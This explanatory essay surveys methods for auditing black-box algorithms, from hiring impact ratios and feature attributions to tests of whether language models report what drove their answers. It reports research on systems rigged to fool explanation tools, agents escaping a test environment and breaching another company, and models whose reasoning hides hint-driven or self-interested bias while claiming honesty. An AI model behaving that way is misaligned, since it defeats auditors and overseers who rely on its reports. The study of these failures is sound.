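# Finding out what drives the outputs of black-box algorithms: tests of inputs, design choices and training data

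## What an algorithm audit measures and what it leaves unexplained

An algorithm audit systematically measures what an automated system does and checks it against a standard, such as equal treatment or a legal threshold. Employers, courts, lenders and social media companies use software that scores or ranks people. To outsiders, this software is usually a black box: they can observe its inputs and outputs, but its workings are secret or too complex to read. An audit can establish that such a system treats two groups differently, but finding out why, and which change would alter the result, takes further methods. Researchers have developed these for systems ranging from simple risk scores to large language models, the text-producing programs behind chatbots.

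*Making Algorithms Public* (Geiger, Tandon and colleagues, 2024) traces this kind of auditing to the American civil rights movements of the 1960s and 1970s, when auditors sent actors of different races to ask about the same kinds of housing, with matching scripts and similar incomes. Black applicants faced more rejections and higher rents. Algorithm audits make the same kind of comparison but test a program instead of a landlord. *AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) says that an audit must also be independent of the team that built the system and must aim to hold someone to account. Its review of 341 academic papers on auditing, along with work by journalists, regulators, law firms and others, found that only some audits led to accountability.

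### One ratio, four possible causes

Suppose a program screens job applications and invites 50% of the applicants from group A and 30% of those from group B. The usual summary is the impact ratio, which *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) defines as a group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most-selected group. Here it is 30/50, or 0.6. Under the four-fifths rule used in American employment practice, a ratio below 0.8 raises a presumption that the procedure may be discriminating in effect and deserves investigation, though *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of New York City's hiring law, describes the rule as a convention with no binding force. Luck could easily explain the gap between the groups if each had ten applicants, but it is not a serious explanation if each had a thousand.

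The screen fails, but the employer can't tell from the ratio what to repair, because several quite different causes would produce the same ratio.

The program may use an input that works against group B, such as gaps in employment. The developer may have trained the model to predict a poor target, such as past managers' opinions of staff instead of job performance. A well-known health-risk algorithm had this type of fault because it used medical costs as a stand-in for illness. Or the training data may contain too few past employees from group B for the model to learn to recognise the good ones.

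The decision threshold, the score above which an applicant gets an invitation, is easier to overlook. Changing it can change the ratio between the groups' invitation rates even though the model still ranks every applicant the same way. If scores in both groups follow a bell curve with the same spread, and group B's average is 0.52 standard deviations below group A's, a threshold at group A's average yields the 50% and 30% in the example. If the employer lowers that threshold by one standard deviation, the rates rise to 84% and 68% and the ratio to 0.81, which passes. If the employer instead raises it by one standard deviation, the rates fall to 16% and 6% and the ratio to 0.40.

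Each cause needs a different fix, and several may act at once. An employer who guesses wrong could pay for new training data when the problem was the outcome the algorithm was trained to predict.

### The arrest-record adverts

Sweeney (2013), *Discrimination in Online Ad Delivery*, shows how long such a question can go unanswered. Latanya Sweeney, a Harvard computer scientist, had noticed that a search for her own name brought up an advert falsely suggesting that she had an arrest record. She then tested 2,184 full names on two websites that carried Google's adverts. To build the list, she started with 63 first names and looked online for real people who had them. Earlier research had identified nearly all of these first names as given mostly to black babies or mostly to white babies.

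The adverts came from Instant Checkmate, a company that sells public records. Some had neutral wording and others mentioned arrest. For names such as DeShawn, Darnell and Jermaine, the arrest wording appeared in 81 to 86% of searches on one site and 92 to 95% on the other. For Geoffrey, Jill and Emma, the figures were 23 to 29% and 0 to 60%. The gap was narrower over the wider sample, at 60% against 48%, according to lecture slides by Data Responsibly that quote Sweeney's figures. If a neutral advert counts as the favourable outcome, the impact ratio is 40/52, or 0.77, just under four fifths. Sweeney also found that the adverts appeared whether or not the company held an arrest record for the name, so the company's arrest records don't explain the difference.

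Other explanations remained possible. An advertiser on Google's system supplies search terms, one or more versions of the advert, and a bid that it pays when somebody clicks. Google runs an auction and decides what to show. Instant Checkmate might have assigned the arrest wording to black-sounding names, or Google's system might have had a bias of its own. The system might also have learned from users: if people clicked on the arrest wording more often when the name sounded black, software that favours adverts that get clicks would show it more often for such names, without anyone intending it. Instant Checkmate said it had given Google the same wording for groups of last names, regardless of first names. Both companies denied racial profiling. Privacy International's *Embedded racism determines online advertising placement* notes that finding the cause would have required more insight into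 the advertising system than Google was willing to give.

Sweeney's percentages fit all of these accounts equally well. A new advertiser could have tested them by placing both wordings against the whole list of names, with equal bids, and recording from the first day which one appeared. A gap that opened only as clicks accumulated would suggest that the clicks caused it. A gap from the start would point to something else in Google's system, and no gap would point back to Instant Checkmate. Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2019) later found, in *Discrimination through Optimization*, that Facebook's delivery of adverts could be skewed even when the advertiser had set very inclusive targeting. This makes the platform's own optimisation a credible cause in general, but does not establish what happened on Google's system six years earlier.

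### New York City's Local Law 144

Sweeney chose what to audit and how to test it, whereas compliance audits follow a procedure set by law. New York City's Local Law 144 was the first law to require one for commercial hiring software. The city passed it in 2021 and began enforcing it in July 2023. According to *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), an employer may use such a tool only if it has had a bias audit within the past year, information about the audit is public, and candidates have received notice.

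The audit is narrow. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) says it must report selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, normally using records of the tool's past use. The rules call for statistically significant results but don't specify which statistical model to use to determine significance. For tools that give a score instead of a yes or no, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. *Local Law 144* (2023), a critique of this measure, objects that it ignores the rest of the distribution. Two groups could have equal shares above the median while nearly all the top scores belonged to one of them. If an employer interviewed only the top tenth, there would be a large disparity that didn't appear in the official figure.

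The law also sets no minimum score. An employer whose tool scores 0.6 may publish the figure and keep using the tool, though it could still face a claim under other discrimination law.

Few employers have published anything. For *Null Compliance*, 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers in the autumn of 2023, and after checks the study counted 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The title refers to the fact that employers judge for themselves whether the law covers their software, so a missing report does not prove a violation. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published reports fell below 0.8, but this may depend more on which employers publish than on how the software performs. Several auditors interviewed for a companion study said they had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it.

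In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller judged the city's enforcement of Local Law 144 "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The Comptroller's report criticised the city's handling of complaints and the accuracy of its compliance reviews. A software vendor's article, *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, reports second-hand that among 32 companies the city had found one problem and the state's auditors at least 17. The city has promised to adopt most of the report's recommendations, according to *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, published by DCI Consulting, a firm that sells algorithm audits. The law was still in effect in August 2026, and the employment lawyers Cunningham and Witt (2026) listed its enforcement gaps among the developments employers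 should know about.

Better enforcement would produce more impact ratios but would not explain them, because the law does not require an explanation. It also gives no guidance on repairing a tool with a bad result. Most employers lease their software, and *Null Compliance* points out that neither the employer nor its auditor typically has direct access to the vendor's training data or the inner workings of the tool. An audit of the hiring screen imagined above would report the impact ratio of 0.6 but not its cause.

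### Cause as the result of an intervention

Going further requires a testable definition of cause, and an experimental one works best here: X drives Y if changing X, with everything else held fixed, changes Y. Such a deliberate change is called an intervention. Suppose the developer removes employment gaps from the hiring model's inputs and changes nothing else. If the ratio rises from 0.6 to 0.75, the gaps were driving part of the disparity, but if it stays at 0.6, they were not, even if they looked suspicious.

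One can intervene in a machine-learning system by changing the inputs for a single case, the threshold, the target, the examples in the training data, the procedure that turns data into a model, or the numbers inside the finished model. The effort required varies widely. Setting a new threshold takes a second, while choosing a different target means training the model again.

Holding everything else fixed is harder when a test involves retraining. Cen and Alur stress that the same training data can yield many different models, which may differ in accuracy and fairness, because the outcome also depends on such things as the initial values of the weights (the adjustable numbers that training sets). Someone who retrains the hiring model on altered data and sees the ratio rise from 0.6 to 0.7 therefore needs to know how much it varies across retrainings on the unaltered data. If it already varies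 between 0.5 and 0.7, the rise is not evidence that altering the data had an effect.

A language model's behavior has more possible sources, because developers train it in stages. In pretraining, the model learns from a vast body of text to predict the next token, a word or part of one. Post-training then shapes how it answers. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. Developers also collect preference data, which are pairs of answers to the same request with one marked as better, and use them either to adjust the model directly or to train a second model that scores answers. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, a scoring model or an automatic check (such as whether code runs) scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers mix and repeat these stages in different ways. If a finished chatbot flatters its users,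 it may have picked up the habit from pretraining text, from example answers, from people who preferred agreeable replies, or from reinforcement learning in which flattery happened to raise scores, and its conversations would look much the same in each case.

### How much access an auditor needs

Which interventions an investigator can carry out depends on what the owner of the system hands over.

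| Access | What it allows | Causes within reach |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | Submitting chosen inputs and recording the outputs | Inputs; also the threshold, if the system returns scores |
| Weights | Reading and altering the model's internal values; training it further | Internal features of the finished model |
| Training data | Searching the examples for gaps, errors and harmful content | Suspects in the data, without a test of whether they mattered |
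| Ability to retrain | Changing data, target or rewards and training again | Data, target, rewards and training procedure |

The literature is not quite consistent in how it labels types of access. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) use "black-box access" for querying a model, "white-box access" for full access to its internals, and "grey-box access" for anything in between. They class training data, documentation and source code as "outside-the-box access", whereas *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) counts training data as white-box.

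People disagree about how much of this an auditor should get. Cen and Alur argue that auditors must at least be able to query the trained model. The same training data, training procedure or architecture can produce many different models, so only the trained model gives firm evidence about the system people will face. Queries also expose few trade secrets, allow tests of situations that have not yet arisen, and keep working when the developer rebuilds the system. To audit a firm's human recruiters this way, an auditor would have to gather them all, give them invented applications, and trust them not to disguise their preferences. Cen and Alur assumed that a program, by contrast, could answer thousands of invented applications without detecting that they were invented.

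Querying an algorithm reveals nothing about its developer's intentions or practices. Around 2017, for instance, one of the formulas that ranked posts in Facebook's news feed gave emoji reactions five times the weight of a "like". The company's own data scientists later found that posts that drew angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation and toxic material. Anyone who had read the formula could have asked about that weight at the start.

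Casper and colleagues think that querying a system is not enough for a thorough audit. The possible inputs are too numerous to cover, so auditors find only the problems they think to look for. A developer who knows the test can adjust the system's answers to it without fixing the underlying flaw. Auditors also cannot tell from queries whether a behavior comes from the model or the filters around it, which they need to know to decide what to repair. Explanations drawn from queries alone are often unreliable, because methods that vary the inputs can fail to identify causal relationships, and the reasons language models give for their decisions tend not to match how the models reached them. Access to training data helps auditors trace a problem to its source. Some object that deeper access would leak valuable secrets. Casper and colleagues reply that auditors could work through restricted interfaces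 or on the developer's premises, as nuclear inspectors do, under confidentiality rules like those for financial auditors.

Cen and Alur agree with Casper and colleagues that queries are not always enough, so their positions are closer than the titles of their papers suggest. They differ on when auditors should get more access. Cen and Alur would add access when it is needed to answer a particular statistical question, and consider full access to the training pipeline often unnecessary. Casper and colleagues would grant deeper access wherever the stakes are high enough to require closer scrutiny.

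Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied their access, number of queries and size. In one task, the auditor estimated the gap between two groups in a classifier's average predictions. More queries cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10 when the auditing network was reasonably large, while deeper access to the classifier cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the gap can be calculated from the outputs alone. In another task, a dishonest developer sometimes reported the classifier's response to a different input from the one the auditor had sent. Auditors that saw only the yes-or-no predictions detected these swaps no better than chance, however many queries they made. Detection improved as auditors saw more of the classifier's internals.

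These results support Cen and Alur on measuring disparities and Casper and colleagues on dishonest developers. But the classifiers in both tasks were small, with five inputs and synthetic data. More importantly, the experiment did not test what explanation requires, because no auditor had to find a cause, and none received training data or a chance to retrain the classifiers.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that developers decide how much access outsiders get to the most advanced AI systems, and often allow only queries. Disclosure laws have so far mostly required descriptions of training data rather than the data itself. Access may remain limited even after a serious incident. Goyal and colleagues recount that after autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, three researchers carried out the only external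 investigation, spending six days at OpenAI's offices. They had seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact their report.

In *The Fallacy of Inscrutability*, the computer scientist Kroll (2018) would attribute this more to power than to any property of the technology. Kroll argues that no system is wholly inscrutable, because people build software for a purpose, choose how to pursue it, and decide when the result is good enough to use. They must have reasons for those decisions, which others can demand and test. In advertising, for example, it may be hard to say why a given person saw a given advert, but companies closely measure clicks and engagement because their income depends on them. Kroll therefore treats the inability to explain an advert as a design choice.

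Kroll wants owners to provide evidence that the system's assumptions hold in the world, more than an explanation of each decision. For example, a lender's model might learn that well-dressed borrowers repay their loans. Good clothes do not make anyone creditworthy, so a lender who checked that assumption would reject the model, whether or not anyone could understand its calculations. Kroll also warns that the effects of an intervention extend beyond the software. Raising the credit scores of a group that a model underrates could lead to more defaults and leave the group worse off if the loans went to the wrong members of that group.

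Kroll's argument that opacity is no excuse is strong against a company that pleads complexity while keeping the means of investigation to itself. It applies less well to language models. The owner of a hiring screen can check it against its single task, but a chatbot's makers specify only a small part of what it will do, and habits such as flattery can arise without anyone choosing them. Kroll answers that understanding such a system "may require careful experimentation" and that an owner who skips this work commits malpractice. Even an owner with access to every weight and training example still has to run those experiments.

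## Testing which inputs drive a decision and which changes would reverse it

The easiest of these experiments, which researchers call perturbation, changes only the model's input. To test whether the hiring screen reacts to employment gaps, an investigator records the score of a real application, deletes the gap and submits the application again. The difference between the two scores is the effect of the gap for that applicant. Repeating this with a few hundred other applications gives an average effect and shows whether a gap lowers some applicants' scores more than others'.

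A common variant tests a feature (one input variable, such as postcode) across all the applications. The investigator shuffles the postcodes among the applicants, runs the applications through the model again, and measures how many decisions change or how much accuracy the model loses. A large loss means the model relies on postcode.

### Correlated features and indirect influence

Either test can miss a feature that matters. Suppose the vendor removed race from the hiring model but kept postcode, and the city is segregated. Changing the applicant's race has no effect because race is not an input, but the postcode still carries information about race into the decision. *Auditing Black-box Models for Indirect Influence* (Adler, Falk and colleagues, 2016) calls this indirect influence and gives the example of redlining, in which lenders excluded race from housing decisions but used postcodes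 closely linked to it. Deleting the postcode as well could remove useful information unrelated to race, and other features may still carry traces of race.

Their method removes those traces from the data and then runs the unchanged model. Suppose the feature to remove is race, recorded as two groups, and another feature is years of experience. The median applicant has ten years in group A and six in group B, so the method gives both eight. It does the same at every percentile. Applicants keep their rank within their own group, but experience now has the same distribution in both groups, so it no longer helps predict race. After treating every other feature this way, the investigator runs the altered applications through the model. The drop in accuracy is the indirect influence of race. If the model was already inaccurate, it is better to count how many of its original decisions stay the same.

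Adler and colleagues compared the two approaches on a synthetic dataset in which feature A was a row number, B was twice A, and C was minus A. The decision tree they trained on it used only A. With an earlier method based on shuffling, the tree's accuracy fell from 100% to 50% for A and did not change for B or C. With the new method, it fell to 50% for A and to 53% for B and C. Both results are correct, because the methods measure different things. Shuffling identifies the column the tree uses, which an engineer needs to know before deleting one. An employer worried about discrimination needs to know what information the decisions depend on, even if the tree gets it from another column, and removing traces shows this.

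The difference also appears in real data. A well-known census dataset records education twice, as a category and as a number. Shuffling either column alone left more than 90% of a decision tree's predictions unchanged, which makes education look unimportant. When Adler and colleagues removed all traces of education, only 65% of the predictions stayed the same.

Their method treats the other features one at a time, so a combination of features may still reveal race. It also attributes influence to any feature correlated with a real cause, as it did with B and C. Sani, Malinsky and Shpitser (2020), in *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning*, try to distinguish causes from mere correlates when the inputs are images. A single pixel in a chest X-ray explains nothing, so they use a radiologist's annotations, such as fluid around the lung. An algorithm tests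 which annotations remain associated with the model's prediction after accounting for others, and discards the causal diagrams that do not fit. It can then label an annotation as a cause of the prediction, as merely sharing a hidden cause with the prediction, or as undecided. The method needs only existing records, but it assumes that causal effects do not cancel each other out and that data is plentiful. Sani and colleagues acknowledge that simulating an intervention directly, where possible, may be more informative.

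### Comparing a risk score with real outcomes

Many outsiders cannot query the model and have only a file of past cases, with the score each person received and what happened afterwards. In *Distill-and-Compare*, Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2017) train two models on such a file. The mimic model learns to reproduce the black box's scores, and the outcome model learns to predict the real outcome, such as whether a borrower defaulted. Both models are sums of curves, one for each feature, with extra terms for pairs of features where needed, so an investigator can compare their curves for age directly. Where the mimic's curve is higher, the black box assigns more risk to people of that age than the outcomes warrant.

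They first tried this on scores whose makeup they knew. One was a published formula for predicting whether someone stopped by the New York police has a weapon. It gives three points for a suspicious object, one for the sight or sound of criminal activity, and one for a bulge in clothing. The mimic model recovered these weights and gave every other feature zero. The other score was the Chicago police's rating of a person's risk of being involved in a shooting. The police had released it alongside 16 features and said that it used only eight. The mimic model gave weight to those eight and none to the rest, which included race and sex. The outcome model, however, showed that the unused features did help to predict shootings. Perturbing the Chicago score could not have revealed this, because perturbation doesn't show whether information that a model ignores would have been useful.

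The harder case was COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica had obtained data on it from a Florida county. The two curves matched for the number of prior offences but differed for race. COMPAS rated black defendants as riskier, and white defendants as less risky, than the recorded outcomes justified. It also overstated the risk of women, and rated 18- and 19-year-olds as low risk although their actual risk appeared to be the highest of any age.

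These findings are less secure than the ones from Chicago. Only 3% of the people in the file were between 18 and 20, and 19% were women. The recorded outcomes may reflect past discrimination, and COMPAS probably used information that the file lacks. Tan and colleagues test for missing information by checking whether the two models make errors on the same people, as they should if both lack a feature that predicts reoffending and that the black box used. The errors had a correlation of 0.10 to 0.13 for COMPAS and close to zero for the other scores. Even the best mimic model was typically off by about two points on COMPAS's ten-point scale. The curve for race may therefore partly reflect information that the courts recorded but ProPublica never received.

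Even with complete data, the comparison would not show whether a score depends on race itself or on proxies for it. Tan and colleagues deliberately include race in the mimic model so that bias is visible in either case. Gallagher (2017), in *New Research Aims to Solve the Problem of AI Bias*, reports that Brendan O'Connor, a computer scientist outside the project, considers such approximations a reasonable way to gain insight when a company refuses to explain its algorithm. That seems fair, provided the investigator can also show how closely the mimic matches the original.

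### Dividing a decision among its inputs

A rejected applicant may want to know how much each feature contributed to the rejection. When features interact, there is no single obvious answer, because the effect of one depends on the others. The Shapley value is a rule for dividing the total effect among the features. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised it in 1953 for sharing the winnings of a game among cooperating players, which here are the features. The same rule can also divide credit among training examples.

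Suppose the average applicant has a 50% chance of an invitation. For one applicant, the model's average output is 40% given only the postcode, 35% given only an employment gap, and 15% given both. Shapley values divide the 35-point fall from 50% to 15% between the two features. Each feature's value is the change it makes when the features are revealed one at a time, averaged over every possible order.

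| Order | Change from postcode | Change from gap |
|---|---|---|
| Postcode first | 50 to 40: −10 | 40 to 15: −25 |
| Gap first | 35 to 15: −20 | 50 to 35: −15 |
| Average | −15 | −20 |

The two averages add up to −35, as they must. In general, v(S) is the model's average output when only the features in the set S are known. The Shapley value of feature j is the average of v(S with j) − v(S) over all orderings of the features, where S contains the features that come before j. With 20 features there are more than a million sets to evaluate, so the popular software SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, estimates the values from a sample.

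Hiding the postcode would raise this applicant's chance by 20 points if the model is given the gap, and by 10 points if it isn't. The Shapley value of −15 for postcode reflects the average of these two effects, but it is easy to misread as the effect of one of them.

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin published in 2016, generates many slightly altered versions of one application, queries the model on all of them, and fits a simple linear formula to the results, giving more weight to the versions closest to the original. The formula's coefficients are the explanation, and they describe how the model responds to small changes in this application. Unlike Shapley values, they need not add up to the difference between this applicant's score and the average score.

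### What goes wrong with attributions

Both methods run the model on people who do not exist. To work out the average output given only a postcode, SHAP usually fills in the other features from other applicants, which can produce a 22-year-old with 25 years of experience. The training data included nobody like that, so the model's output is close to arbitrary, but it still counts towards the explanation. An analyst can instead fill in the missing features only from applicants who resemble this one, but then a feature that the model ignores can receive a large share of the credit because it predicts features that the model uses.

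Developers can also cheat tests that use invented applicants. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, built classifiers that discriminated by race or sex and added a component that recognised the artificial inputs that explanation methods generate. The classifiers applied the discriminatory rule to real cases and a harmless rule based on an irrelevant feature to artificial ones, so the explanations pointed to the irrelevant feature. An auditor who relies on such a tool therefore trusts the developer not to have prepared for it. Matched pairs of realistic applications are harder to recognise as tests.

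The methods often disagree even on systems that aren't designed to mislead them. Krishna, Han and colleagues described this in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) and found that practitioners had no principled way to decide which explanation to believe. A single method can also give different results depending on how it is set up. Integrated Gradients, a relative of SHAP for neural networks, adds up the model's sensitivity to each feature along a straight path from a reference input to the real one. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues compared two ordinary choices of reference input in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) and got different results, and the method has no rule for deciding which choice is right.

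Their main result is a theorem about what can be inferred from such numbers. It covers every attribution method that is complete and linear, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. A method is complete if the attributions add up to the difference between the output for this case and the average output over some reference cases. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, a feature's attribution depends only on that feature's function.

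Suppose a model scores applicants only on the length of their employment gap. Completeness then requires the gap's attribution to equal an applicant's score minus the average score. If the applicant scores 40 and the average is 50, the attribution is −10. It depends only on those two scores, so it doesn't show whether a slightly longer gap would lower the score, raise it or leave it unchanged.

Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this holds much more widely. For any two ways the output might respond to small changes in a feature, there are two models, one that behaves each way, with identical attributions for that feature. Somebody who sees only the attributions cannot tell the models apart, and so cannot be sure of doing better than random guessing. The theorem requires models flexible enough to respond differently in different parts of the input range, which includes ordinary neural networks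 but not linear models. It undermines some confident uses of these tools. In one analysis of cancer trials, for instance, researchers took Shapley values close to zero as evidence that certain eligibility rules had no effect on the survival results. That conclusion may be correct, but it does not follow from the values.

Theorems about the worst case may not matter much in practice, so the researchers also trained networks on five tabular and three image datasets. They tested how well each method predicted whether raising a feature would raise or lower the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to chance in almost every experiment. LIME and the model's plain gradient, meaning its slope at the case in question, did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but no method clearly beat chance on images.

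As a remedy, they suggest deciding exactly what one wants to know and then querying the model until the answer is clear. In their example, which assumes a limit on how sharply the output can change, about 20,000 queries are enough to find out whether a model responds to small changes in any of ten features, with no false alarms and more than a 90% chance of catching a real effect. This method also uses perturbation, but to answer a specific question. Shapley values still correctly answer a different question, which is how to divide up the gap between one case and the average, but they can mislead people who read them as predictions of what a change would do.

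### Interpretable models as an alternative

Rudin (2019), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, recommends avoiding these difficulties by not using black boxes for such decisions. An explanation that matched the black box in every case could replace it, and any other explanation is wrong for some people, without anyone knowing which. Rudin proposes models that people can read directly, such as short lists of rules or scores that add up a few whole-number points. A rule list using only age, sex and prior offences predicted rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS.

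The results of Tan and colleagues suggest that a simple model loses little or no accuracy on data of this kind, contrary to the usual objection. They measured accuracy on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On the COMPAS data, their readable sum of curves scored 0.74 and a random forest, which combines hundreds of decision trees, scored 0.73. On the loan data, the scores were 0.69 and 0.68. The forest scored higher only on the data about weapons found in police stops, by 0.87 to 0.85.

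Other replies are harder to answer. No one has a readable model that can recognise tumours or hold a conversation as well as a large neural network. People can also miss mistakes in a readable model. In experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021), people predicted flat prices with the help of a model, and those who could see its workings were worse at spotting its large errors, apparently because they had too much to take in. A rule that everyone can read may still be unfair. And an auditor examining a system already in use cannot choose its design.

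When software scores people from a table of facts about them, as most hiring, lending and bail software does, I would put the burden of proof on whoever wants to use a black box.

 

### Changes that would reverse a decision

Rejected applicants often care more about what would have got them an invitation than about how much each feature contributed. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2018), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, propose telling them the smallest change to the application that would have reversed the decision. A computer searches for this change, measuring its size relative to how much each feature normally varies. Because the search runs the model on the altered application, the explanation is guaranteed to be true of the model, which is not the case for an attribution.

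Suppose a screening algorithm invites every applicant who scores at least 60. It adds 4 points for each professional certificate and 3 for each year of experience, and subtracts 8 for each year out of work. An applicant with one year out of work scores 52. The applicant would have been invited with no year out of work, two more certificates, or three more years of experience. A search for the fewest and smallest changes that would reverse the decision will probably pick the year out of work. The applicant can then contest how that year was counted, but can't change the fact that they were out of work.

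Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2019), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, restrict the search to changes that a person can make. They define recourse as a person's ability to obtain a better decision by acting. The search therefore cannot lower someone's age, alter their past or add half a certificate. For models that score people by adding up points, their method either finds the easiest set of actions that would change the decision or proves that none exists. An auditor can use such proofs to identify people whom the model will reject whatever they do.

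The applicant is now told to earn two certificates, and leaves work for a year to study. The certificates add 8 points, the second year out of work takes off 8, and the score is still 52. The advice failed because it assumed that each feature could change without affecting the others. Sani and colleagues point out that many methods of this type make this assumption, which is false in most settings of interest. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2021) therefore search over actions instead of altered applications, and use a causal model to work out everything that each action would change. This requires knowing the causal model, and nobody knows it well for people's careers and finances.

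Advice also goes out of date. If the employer raises the threshold to 62 while the applicant is taking evening classes, two certificates are no longer enough. Lenders such as Lending Club, whose scores Tan and colleagues studied, routinely update their models. Following the advice can also prompt an update. If certificates marked out diligent people but did nothing to improve their work, they will predict performance less well once every rejected applicant has two, and a retrained model will give them less weight. An employer can build a safety margin into its advice or promise to honour it for a fixed time, but the promise means inviting people whom the new model would reject.

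### Whether language models report what influenced them

An investigator can test a language model by editing one fact in its input, the prompt. Answers vary from run to run, so the investigator has to repeat the test many times. Unlike a risk score, the output of many language models includes written reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before the answer. The investigator can check whether this reasoning mentions the fact that made the difference.

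Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated this for job, loan and university applications. One language model suggests attributes that might matter and, for each attribute, writes two versions of each application, one with it and one without. The model under test decides on both. If significantly more decisions flip in one direction than in the other, the attribute has an effect. If the tested model's reasoning also cites the attribute in no more than 30% of the flipped cases, the researchers class the effect as an unverbalised bias. By bias they mean any systematic effect, fair or not.

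They found such effects in all seven models they tested, most of which were released in 2025. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, approved loans 3.7 percentage points more often when the applicant belonged to a minority religion, and cited religion in only 12.4% of the decisions that flipped. In one pair of applications with identical finances, it treated the debt as an insurmountable problem in one version and as outweighed by good credit in the other. Every unverbalised gender effect favoured women and every racial one favoured minority applicants, mostly by two to six points. The edits are a weakness of the method, because a changed name may suggest a different occupation or background as well as a different sex. The researchers discarded 42% of their candidate attributes because the two versions differed in other ways. The method also finds only effects that the first model suggests.

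Other researchers plant a hint in the prompt of a multiple-choice question, such as a remark that a professor favours answer C. If the model switches to C, its reasoning should mention the professor. Chen, Benton and colleagues reported in 2025 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged such hints 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended the test to 12 models with public weights and 10,276 cases in which a hint had changed the answer. The acknowledgement rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Models acknowledged the hint least often when it was a claim that they had given the same answer before (35.5%), and most often when it was an answer key obtained without permission (79.4%).

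These rates depend heavily on how one measures them. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test, almost twice the earlier figure, perhaps because Young's hints were more explicit. Across all the models, two methods of classifying the same reasoning gave 69.7% and 82.6%. The rates depend even more on which text one checks. A rough keyword count found references to the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning traces but in only 28.6% of the final answers, which may be all that a user reads.

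Hints have also become less useful as a test because recent models often ignore them. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) instead test whether a model's own preferences influence its estimates. They ask the model for an accurate estimate of, for instance, the number of spots on all living giraffes, and tell it that the user will donate to a good cause if the estimate is above a threshold and to a bad cause if it is below. In a second prompt, they swap the causes. The threshold is the model's median estimate when no donation is mentioned, so if a model ignored the donations, its estimates would send the money to the good cause half the time. Estimates from Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so about 90% of the time, and those from GPT-5.6 about 58%.

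Gemini and the Qwen models often wrote that they were aiming for the good cause, while Claude models often wrote that they were ignoring the bet. In one example, Claude Opus 4.6 needed a figure below 40 million to trigger the good donation. It started at 54 million and repeatedly revised its assumptions until it reached 36 million, while insisting that it was giving an honest estimate. A single answer like this can't prove bias, since an unbiased model would sometimes reach 36 million too. Betley and colleagues therefore calculate how many answers must have been biased to produce the overall pattern, and assume as far as possible that the biased answers were the ones that admitted it. Even under that generous assumption, much of the bias in Claude models was in answers that denied it.

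The bet is artificial, but a more ordinary question gave a similar result. Claude models rated the AI bubble as less likely to burst when the user was considering an investment in Anthropic, their developer, than when the user named another company. GPT models showed no such effect, and Gemini showed a slight bias against Google. The figures can't be used to rank the models by honesty, because the researchers developed most of the tests on Claude, and a model that doesn't prefer either outcome has no preference to conceal.

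A model can also err by crediting information that made no difference. In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) measured how often models' final answers made this error and how often they failed to credit information that did make a difference. They gave a model a question with a user's suggested answer, then asked the question four more times without the suggestion. They counted the suggestion as influential if the model had adopted the suggested answer but gave it at most once in the four reruns. Nine of the eleven frontier models credited only 1 to 31% of influential suggestions. GPT-5 mini credited 71% of them, but it also credited 65% of the suggestions that had made no difference, so its acknowledgements were almost useless for telling the two apart. GPT-5.5 did better, crediting 55% of influential suggestions and 23% of those that had made no difference.

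Asking for explanations in a different way does not reliably help. A model can describe what change to the input would have altered its answer, as a counterfactual explanation does for a loan decision. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026), models told to pick out the evidence first gave explanations that looked more like human ones but matched their own behaviour less well. A stricter test is whether an explanation helps anyone predict what the model will do. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) applies this test by asking a second model to predict the first model's answer to an altered question from the original question, answer and explanation.

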